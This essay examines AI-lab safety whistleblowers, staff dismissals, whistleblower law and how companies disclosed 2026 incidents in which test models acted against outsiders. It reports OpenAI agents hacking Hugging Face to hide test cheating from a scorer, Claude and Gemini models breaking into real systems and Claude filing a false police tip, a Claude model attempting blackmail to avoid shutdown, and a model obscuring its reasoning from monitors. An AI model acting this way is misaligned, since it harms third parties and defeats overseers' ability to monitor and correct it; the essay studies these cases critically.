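When an internal safety concern becomes public, the company can agree with it, which is easiest when its leaders have already said much the same. It can also dispute the facts. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and spread the work among other teams. A spokesperson replied that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that research leaders for each kind of danger all reported to the head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). In both accounts, senior people in separate areas handle separate risks, and the disagreement is largely over whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

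Some disputes are about the critic's own conduct. In early 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denied, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. The complaint could be valid even if she was right about the product, or it could be a weak one that the company used to remove a critic. Only people who have seen the evidence behind it can say which.

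Companies often decline to explain a dismissal because personnel matters are confidential. Confidentiality keeps employees' alleged misconduct from being published and protects the company in a lawsuit, but it also makes the company's account impossible to check.

Other companies change the policy that caused the complaint, or reorganise the teams of the people who complained. Platformer described a familiar sequence in which idealistic employees speak out, and the company dissolves their team and then announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. Something similar had already happened at Google with its ethicists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

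A company can also restrict what its staff say. Tom Cunningham, who did economic research at OpenAI, left in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). In an internal reply quoted by Windows Central, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the company should "build solutions" as well as raise problems, because it is the one putting AI into the world. Kwon has a point about responsibility, but if researchers can publish a problem only once the company has a solution, the public will hear least about the problems that are hardest to solve.

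### OpenAI's departures and exit agreements, May 2024

Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in the same week, after several less famous safety researchers had already gone. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had neglected safety and given his team too little computing power. Altman and Greg Brockman responded in a joint post that reaffirmed the company's commitment to safety and said that working out how to make a new technology safe "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Such a reassurance can't establish whether Leike's team got the computing power it asked for.

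That same week, Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which for many employees was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and safety, refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

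Altman apologised on 18 May, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause should never have existed and that he was embarrassed because he "did not know this was happening" and should have. He added that staff had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month. Within days, OpenAI said it would not enforce the clause (SiliconANGLE, 2024), and it released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company.

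Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to take back former employees' equity. His signature shows that he approved the documents, but he may not have read them closely, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare. His denial could be true, but that would mean the head of a company that relied on being trusted about safety had not noticed how the company was silencing the people who knew most about it.

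OpenAI has admitted that the clause existed. It says it never carried out the threat, which may be true, but the threat could still have silenced people. Anyone who kept quiet to protect their savings would have left no trace, so nobody can say how much information the agreements suppressed or whether any of it concerned danger.

In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had barred criticism. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company would not enforce the ban against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. The most coercive part of OpenAI's terms was the threat to take vested equity from people who refused to sign, and there is no sign that Anthropic made a similar threat.

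The publicity had some effect on OpenAI's other promises. In a letter, a group of US senators asked whether the company still planned to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research (US Senate, 2024). Altman answered publicly that it was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company". This broadened the original pledge, which was for aligning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI could meet the new version partly with ordinary safety work, such as stopping ChatGPT from giving harmful answers.

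### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Coxon wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, he said people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he urged other researchers to consider using the moment to "call for different conditions". The posts had more than 100 million views by the next day.

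Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report MPR News published as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, answered first, writing that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Few companies would let a senior employee publicly endorse such an attack by someone who had just quit, so his reply is good evidence that Anthropic's staff could speak freely on this subject at the time. However, Hubinger was also repeating a warning that his own chief executive had often given. Naming a particular release that he thought Anthropic should have stopped would have been a harder test of that freedom.

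Coxon was more measured in his interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop* than in his posts. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make companies "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process". He also thought people at the company sometimes exaggerated the threat from OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead. His testimony is useful on the mood inside the company and the arguments people used, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic broke a rule.

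He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had spent most of his three years in frontier AI at OpenAI, although the headlines presented him as an Anthropic insider. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak and could truthfully say he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned OpenAI shares, but he had accused both companies, so it is hard to see how owning them would have given him a reason to make the claim.

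Courtney Rozen reported for Reuters that politicians responded more broadly than they had to earlier warnings from staff. Most who called for new rules were Democrats, including Senators Patty Murray, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly, but some Republicans joined them. Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of the House on AI, and Senator Ted Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

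Thune said in July, well before Coxon resigned, that he had spent "quite a while" on the bill, so The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) gives Coxon too much credit when it says his resignation brought those three senators together. Coxon probably made the bill more urgent, or at least made more politicians want to talk about it. That week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI letters demanding answers. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, but OpenAI's escaped agents gave the senators something specific to ask about.

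### OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. Korbak was the technical contact for METR in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang co-led the programme for writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

All three cared about whether people can keep monitoring advanced models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made this reasoning harder to see. OpenAI suspected a leak and began an investigation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarised reporting by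 the *Wall Street Journal*. Security staff reportedly asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The staff found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI said the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct by all three (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it didn't publish the details.

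The researchers replied on 8 October in a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that they had acted within OpenAI's working norms and that they feared their dismissal would frighten former colleagues into silence. They asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

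The two sides' statements are compatible on several points:

- OpenAI dismissed all three after an investigation into how they had handled information.
- Korbak's job required him to talk to METR.
- Balesni shared some materials with outsiders. He says he first removed the sensitive details and kept his managers informed.
- Wang had access to an executive's email. She says the company gave it to her for recruiting, failed to remove it when she asked, and learned from her within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

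OpenAI hasn't publicly confirmed the explanations that Balesni and Wang gave. The disagreements are more serious:

- OpenAI says its policies were clear. The researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its rules as it went.
- OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. They deny giving confidential information to anyone outside and deny being the source of the article about Astra.
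- Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it answered *Fortune*.
- Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI denies it.

Outsiders don't know which documents or messages OpenAI objected to, which rules it thinks each person broke, or who spoke to The Information. The researchers mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo and said nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

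The disappearing messages don't show whether the researchers leaked secrets, because a leaker and a security-conscious researcher who had leaked nothing would both want their messages to vanish. If the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to prove their case.

OpenAI's suspicion had some basis, since publicity about a model that is hard to monitor might seem to help people campaigning against such models. But the researchers said the article had damaged their own effort to negotiate limits with other companies, which depended on those companies trusting one another. Without the documents, both accounts are plausible.

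OpenAI's earlier dismissals are equally hard to interpret. In April 2024, the company dismissed the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Critics can see a company that uses leaks as a pretext for removing safety staff, while OpenAI can point to a rule that it has enforced before. Knowing how the company treats people who mishandle information but have never criticised it on safety would help in judging between these explanations. If an engineer who sent a friend similar material got only a warning, the October dismissals would look like retaliation.

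In their letter, Representative Greg Casar and the other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They gave the company until 13 November to answer and asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. A blanket promise would be hard for any company to make, since safety information can include instructions for defeating a model's safeguards. OpenAI could more easily grant the researchers' request for written rules on working with outsiders, which would also make it easier to tell who had broken them.

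### Who speaks and who stays silent

These episodes involve the small number of people who chose to speak or whose disputes became news. Employees satisfied with their company's safety work have little reason to write an open letter, and frightened employees may not write one either, so the number of public complaints is a poor measure of how worried staff are.

Suppose two companies each have 100 people working on safety. At the first, 20 have serious concerns and half of them are willing to say so in public, so the company has ten public critics. At the second, 60 have serious concerns but only one in 20 of them will speak publicly, so it has three. Staff at the first company are less worried and less afraid to speak, but a newspaper reader would think that company was in more trouble.

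The 2024 open letter shows the fear fairly directly. Six of its thirteen signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" inside the company on publishing research about the risks of very capable AI. He suspected that many who left shared his view that OpenAI wasn't ready for what it was building.

Departures are easier to count than concerns that staff keep private. Fortune reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the months before August 2024, and Gizmodo compiled a timeline of the company's safety leaders leaving between 2024 and 2026. But people leave for money, exhaustion or a better job as well as on principle. Without departure rates for similar staff in other teams and at other companies, it's unclear how much of the turnover came from disagreements about safety.

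Staff are much more willing to sign something that doesn't accuse their employer. Korbak and colleagues noted that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 petition on pacing AI development, whose request company leaders could also support. The signatures show widespread concern about the AI race, but not how many signers thought OpenAI itself was behaving badly.

An evaluator with employee-level access could reduce this problem by confidentially interviewing a random sample of safety staff, along with people who had recently left, and asking everyone the same questions. A random sample would include both satisfied and frightened employees. The company would have to agree not to find out who said what, and employees would have to trust that promise, which would be harder at OpenAI after the October dismissals.

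### What the law protects

The signers of the 2024 letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were "insufficient" because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the dangers the signers feared were not yet regulated, as The Verge Today reported. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline can help if managers don't know about a problem, but it is much less useful to someone who objects to a decision senior management has already made.

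California's Senate Bill 53 protects frontier developers' employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for reporting it. The activities don't have to be illegal, but the employee needs reasonable cause to believe they pose such a danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

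If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must meet a demanding standard: it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for a legitimate reason. A breach of the rules on confidential information is the sort of reason a company would offer, so an employee who has been careless with documents is in a much weaker position.

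The law also protects employees only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists, outside evaluators such as METR, or independent researchers such as Greenblatt. Even if a court accepted everything Korbak and his colleagues said, their conversations with outsiders would not be protected. Concerns they had raised inside OpenAI might be, if they involved a sufficiently serious danger. Coxon's posts would not have qualified either, but he had already decided to leave, and he revealed opinions rather than secrets.

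Other laws help in narrower cases. California also protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to their managers. Federal rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission. Employees of publicly traded companies are also protected if they report suspected fraud against shareholders, which could include a false statement about safety in a securities filing. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they sometimes protect people who go straight to the public, such as when the danger is imminent. Most frontier researchers work in the United States, however, where those who want to warn the public about an unsafe test usually have stronger legal protection if they write to the attorney general than if they write to METR.

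## How companies disclose and explain failures of their AI systems

When an employee reports a danger to a manager or the attorney general, the person who receives the report decides what the public hears about it. Silence is riskier for a company once its AI system has harmed an outsider, because the victim can also make the harm public. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had to explain why models under test had acted against people and companies that had no part in the tests. The companies gave some explanations within days and others after weeks, variously blaming the models, a contractor and the company itself.

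### How much blame to accept

The best-known theory of what an organisation should say after a failure is situational crisis communication theory, which Timothy Coombs set out in *Protecting Organization Reputations During a Crisis* (2007). Its central claim is that the more responsible people hold an organisation for a crisis, the more responsibility the organisation must accept in its response.

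People assign little responsibility to an organisation that is itself a victim of the crisis, for example of an earthquake or a malicious rumour. They assign somewhat more when equipment fails by accident, and most when the crisis was preventable, perhaps because an employee made a mistake or managers knowingly took a risk. Blame also grows if the organisation has had similar crises before or already had a bad reputation.

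Coombs groups the main responses into three types: deny, diminish and rebuild. In a denial, an organisation says there was no crisis or that someone else caused it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. They had also used Modal, a cloud company. In a reworded statement that Fortune (2026) quoted, Modal said its infrastructure "was not compromised in any way" and pointed to a customer's insecure set-up. OpenAI later gave a similar account, so this denial appears to be true.

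An organisation uses a diminishing strategy when it accepts a connection to the crisis but argues that it had little control or that the harm was small. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that a group of cases, including a false tip to the police about a murder, had "minimal real-world impact".

In a "rebuild" response to a crisis, an organisation apologises, compensates the victims or both. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) comes close to this. The company wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", described warnings it had missed and listed new controls, but it did not apologise.

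Coombs thinks an organisation should first tell people how to protect themselves and show concern for the victims. After an accident, he then recommends "diminishing", which means playing down the harm or the organisation's control over it. He recommends "rebuilding", which means apologising or offering compensation, if the crisis was preventable or the accident resembles earlier ones.

Coombs's theory advises companies on how to protect their reputations, and a company can follow it without being honest. The right response depends on what people believe caused the crisis, and they often learn the cause from the company. Coombs counts technical errors as accidents and human errors as preventable, so an AI company has a reason to blame a failure on its system rather than its staff. But the distinction is hard to apply to an AI agent, because people chose how to train it, what it could access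 and how closely to monitor it.

*Rogue Machines and Crisis Communication* (2021), by Andrew Prahl and Winston Goh, is an early work of crisis communication research on how companies respond in public when their AI fails. It appeared before ChatGPT, so it is a limited guide to failures in which hundreds of agents act together. Public statements also can't show what a company's engineers knew at the time, which became the main question in 2026.

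### The grammar of blame

A company can truthfully describe the same failure in ways that blame different parties. It can say that the model caused the failure, that a customer or attacker misused the model, or that the company itself failed to prevent it.

In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its release. The company blamed "a coordinated attack" by some users, then said it took full responsibility for not having foreseen the possibility. Both statements were justified, since users had provoked the chatbot on purpose and Microsoft should have expected them to.

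Companies admit less in court, where an admission can make them liable for damages. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In its response to the lawsuit that November, OpenAI attributed the harm partly to his "misuse" of the product and said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The filing is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed, because lawyers routinely raise every available defence, but the public saw it as the company blaming a teenager who had died.

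A company can also present itself as the victim of misuse. In February 2026 Google reported that "commercially motivated" outsiders had prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to try to copy it. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) observed that the report cast Google as "the victim and the hero", and that this is common when companies assess threats to their own products.

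OpenAI's wording changed between its two main accounts of the Hugging Face attack as the investigation went on. In the first, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) made "the models" the subject of nearly every sentence about the attack, and used the passive voice to explain that its usual safeguards "were intentionally not enabled during this evaluation". That sentence doesn't say who left them off. By 26 August the company was writing that "we did not extend the powerful safeguards" to all internal tests, which makes OpenAI responsible for the gap. However, elsewhere in the July post OpenAI did write that "we" ran the test without some protections.

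Making the model the subject of the sentence is often accurate. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and "we attacked Hugging Face" would suggest that somebody had. But an account that describes only the model's actions leaves out who set up the test, who had been warned and who let it continue.

Journalists sometimes describe AI failures more dramatically than the companies do. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the July announcement for the German broadcaster DW, but OpenAI's post doesn't contain the word "rogue". The article also quoted Sam Altman's milder description, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", which doesn't carry the suggestion that a machine turned against its makers.

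### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to the agents. On 20 July they connected the agents to the attack, and on 21 July the company told the public.

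OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, a day after understanding it, but its first account was flattering. The headline described OpenAI and Hugging Face as partners addressing an incident, and OpenAI wrote in the post that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the 19 July alert, but the post didn't date the discovery, so readers couldn't see that it came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI hadn't known about the attack until Hugging Face wrote about it.

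Executives at other AI companies soon demanded more detail. Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI was "still really doing full investigation", Fortune (2026) reported. This was a fair answer three days after the announcement, because an early account has to be incomplete and a company that waits until it is certain will be accused of hiding something. On 28 July, OpenAI added new facts to its post, including that its models had also got into accounts on four other services during the incident.

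The most damaging admission, in the August report, was that an internal team had noticed an agent communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. CyberScoop reported that a monitoring tool also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that the run was allowed to continue. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it didn't understand what the earlier team had seen, and the tests resumed.

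It is hard to give one date when OpenAI "knew" about the incident, because one team understood part of it in May and the company as a whole understood it on 20 July. A company can honestly choose the later date, and usually looks better if it does. OpenAI published both dates and wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In Coombs's terms, that admission moves the incident from an accident towards a preventable crisis.

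The explanation of the agents' goal also changed. In July, OpenAI said they had been "hyperfocused" on finding the answers to a difficult test of hacking ability. METR and Redwood Research, which joined its investigation, published a 91-page report on 26 August with a more disturbing explanation. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The investigators told Forlini that the agents then spent nearly all their effort on making the answers look legitimately earned to the automated scorer, and that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, and some 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

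According to this account, the agents were covering up their cheating, which is a worse sign than the cheating itself. In its own August account, OpenAI agrees that many of the agents already had the answers, and adds that its scorer didn't check how they had obtained them, so the attack gained them nothing.

METR and Redwood worked under OpenAI's terms. Platformer reported that three researchers had six days spread over July and August. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' written reasoning. Redwood wrote that OpenAI had redacted some information the investigators considered important, and that they changed some of their emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to confirm it.

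OpenAI also limited the outside investigators to events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers most of the attack, but it begins after the missed warnings and ends before anyone at OpenAI detected the intrusion. The investigation was therefore strongest on how the agents behaved, and the public still depends largely on OpenAI to learn what people at the company knew and did.

As Platformer pointed out, no law required OpenAI to publish this much. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but it mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the reports are confidential.

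### Anthropic, Google and the same contractor

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the review covered more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems on three occasions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed until that week. Anthropic told the victims on Monday 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Thursday.

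Anthropic first said that a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, a security firm that ran the tests, had left the models connected to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August 2026, still attributed the access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet but not what they did there.

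On 9 September Anthropic addressed Claude's behaviour. It found "biased reasoning", meaning that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic had first focused on a contractor's mistake. It now accepted more responsibility, acknowledging faults in its own product and giving METR access for at least eight weeks to investigate, although no new victim had emerged to force it to do so.

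The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had meanwhile disclosed a separate case. It reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the scope of its test in nine of 43 runs. These actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then its normal practice, so its report exposed a weakness in its own methods as well as in Anthropic's model.

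Google had also used Irregular. In May, its Gemini models broke into three companies during a test Irregular was running. The test involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and the models had internet access by mistake. Irregular said it notified the "relevant labs" in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them.

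Google had decided that its Gemini model's intrusions into three other companies' systems didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It had some grounds for this, since it had contacted the affected companies and the models reportedly stopped once they identified the systems as real. But Anthropic learned of similar intrusions involving the same contractor in the same week and disclosed them within days. Google said nothing publicly about its own for about seven weeks, while governments and competitors were debating this kind of failure.

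Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the company had worked with its partner, Irregular, on changes "they've now made to their testing processes", which attributes the fix to Irregular. According to i24NEWS's *Google says Gemini accessed external companies’ systems during cybersecurity test* (2026), she also said the incidents showed the importance of training powerful models "to behave responsibly", which at least allows that the model was part of the problem. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, concluded that the details pointed to human error.

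### The false police tip

The incident easiest for the public to understand involved a false tip to the police rather than hacking. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. It claimed to remember "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

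Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic plainly admitted this gap in its instructions, but a person given them would probably still have known not to invent a witness statement.

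Anthropic found Claude's false tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October and the public on 9 October. The police found that their system had marked the tip as spam and that no investigator had received it. They still called the delay "unacceptable", and said in a statement quoted by Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

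"Minimal real-world impact" is therefore accurate, but it describes only the outcome, and the police were also concerned about what could have happened. A spam filter, not Anthropic, prevented the harm. Coombs's theory also supports accepting more responsibility in this case, because this was at least the third time in three months that the public had heard about a Claude model acting on the real internet during a test. Besides minimising the incident, Anthropic said it was changing its training, and it turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

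The main disclosures of 2026 compare as follows:

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | Who disclosed it | How the company described the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Mainly 8–13 July | Warning signs in late May; its role on 20 July | The attack on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | At first, models fixated on a test; later also weak monitoring and slow escalation |
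| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | During earlier tests | By 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic | At first, a misunderstanding with a contractor; later also the model's recklessness |
| Gemini models enter three companies' systems | May | Late July | 18 September | The *Wall Street Journal*, then Google | A contractor's testing process, with a nod to model training |
| Claude model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | Anthropic | Instructions that did not forbid submitting forms, and the model's behaviour |

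The companies, except Google, generally spoke soon after they understood what had happened, but noticing the failures took much longer. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip and another 11 to publish it, so better monitoring would have shortened the delay far more than faster publication.

### When a nearby human takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over what the system did. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after its speed readings failed, and the public account focused on the errors of pilots who suddenly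 had to fly a plane that normally flew itself.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. Uber had given her the tedious job of monitoring a car that rarely required her to intervene. Federal investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

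Irregular looks a little like a crumple zone for the AI companies, since Anthropic and Google both pointed to its part in their failures. But Irregular is a specialist firm that ran the tests, so it had far more control than a safety driver, and it accepted that it had issues to fix. The fault was probably shared. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies hadn't fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Each AI company could also have checked the arrangements before giving Irregular a model trained to be good at hacking.

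In its August account, OpenAI blamed the missed warnings on unclear rules about when to escalate a concern and who could stop a test, not on an individual. This explanation is probably fairer and more useful than naming whoever let the run continue in June. The company has not linked its October dismissal of two of the investigators to the incident.

### Cruise in 2023

Explaining a failure badly can damage a company more than the failure itself. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, badly injuring her.

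Cruise began in a fairly strong position because another driver had caused the first collision and fled. Cruise told journalists that its car had braked hard. By the next morning, many of its employees knew that the car had also dragged the pedestrian, but the company didn't correct what it had told the press. In meetings with regulators, its staff tried to show the full video and let regulators see for themselves what had happened. Poor internet connections interrupted some of the showings, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging.

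California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it said the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, resigned in November. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian before the company met the state's motor vehicle department. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to deceive them.

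In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency over incomplete crash reports. In a separate criminal case, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing the cost and growing competition. Losing its permits did Cruise far more harm than the fines, and the permits were harder to recover because regulators had lost trust in the company.

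Cruise's staff seem to have been so keen to correct the false impression that their car had caused the accident that they left another false impression in place. Companies run the same risk whenever they correct the press on a point in their favor while knowing other, unfavorable facts.

In the closest parallel from 2026, House Democrats complained that OpenAI's answer to their first letter left out employees' warnings about poor monitoring. The parallel is incomplete because the complaint rests on a leak and OpenAI had already publicly admitted that it missed signs in May. But if the leak is accurate, the omission could damage OpenAI's standing with Congress more than the warnings themselves would have.

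### Candour or advertising

An account of a dangerous failure can also advertise a powerful product. OpenAI's July post about the break-in at another company called the attack "unprecedented", referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart of models' growing hacking skills, and encouraged security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. All of this may have been useful to defenders, but it also promoted OpenAI's products. The blogger behind Notes by Lex wondered how much of the announcement was marketing, but thought Hugging Face's own disclosure felt genuine.

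A company's account of an AI failure invites more suspicion when the company invented the situation. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in a safety test to avoid being shut down. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a later experiment in which Claude kept raising a safety concern after a fictional version of Dario Amodei told it to stop. The Bureau noted that researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, which raises questions about the company's incentives and about what the results prove. The lead researcher replied that the scenarios still expose serious gaps in control and accountability. Such experiments harm nobody outside the company, so there is no victim to give a competing account.

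A 2025 commentary in Fortune described Anthropic's report on the blackmail test as transparent and called for more such openness from every AI company. It also raised the question of whether the backlash would discourage others from being as open. This is a serious drawback of treating every disclosure as a stunt, since companies will publish less if they expect ridicule when they do and no criticism when they stay silent.

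Some of the failures Anthropic has disclosed are embarrassing rather than impressive, which doesn't fit well with the idea that companies disclose failures mainly to advertise how powerful their models are. One involved a small model that lies to the police. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another. Discovering that gap led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and to think it more likely than before that there were similar issues it didn't know about. These disclosures do promote Anthropic's honesty, which is part of its brand. That is much less worrying than advertising power, although outsiders can't tell whether the company also publishes the failures it would most like to hide.

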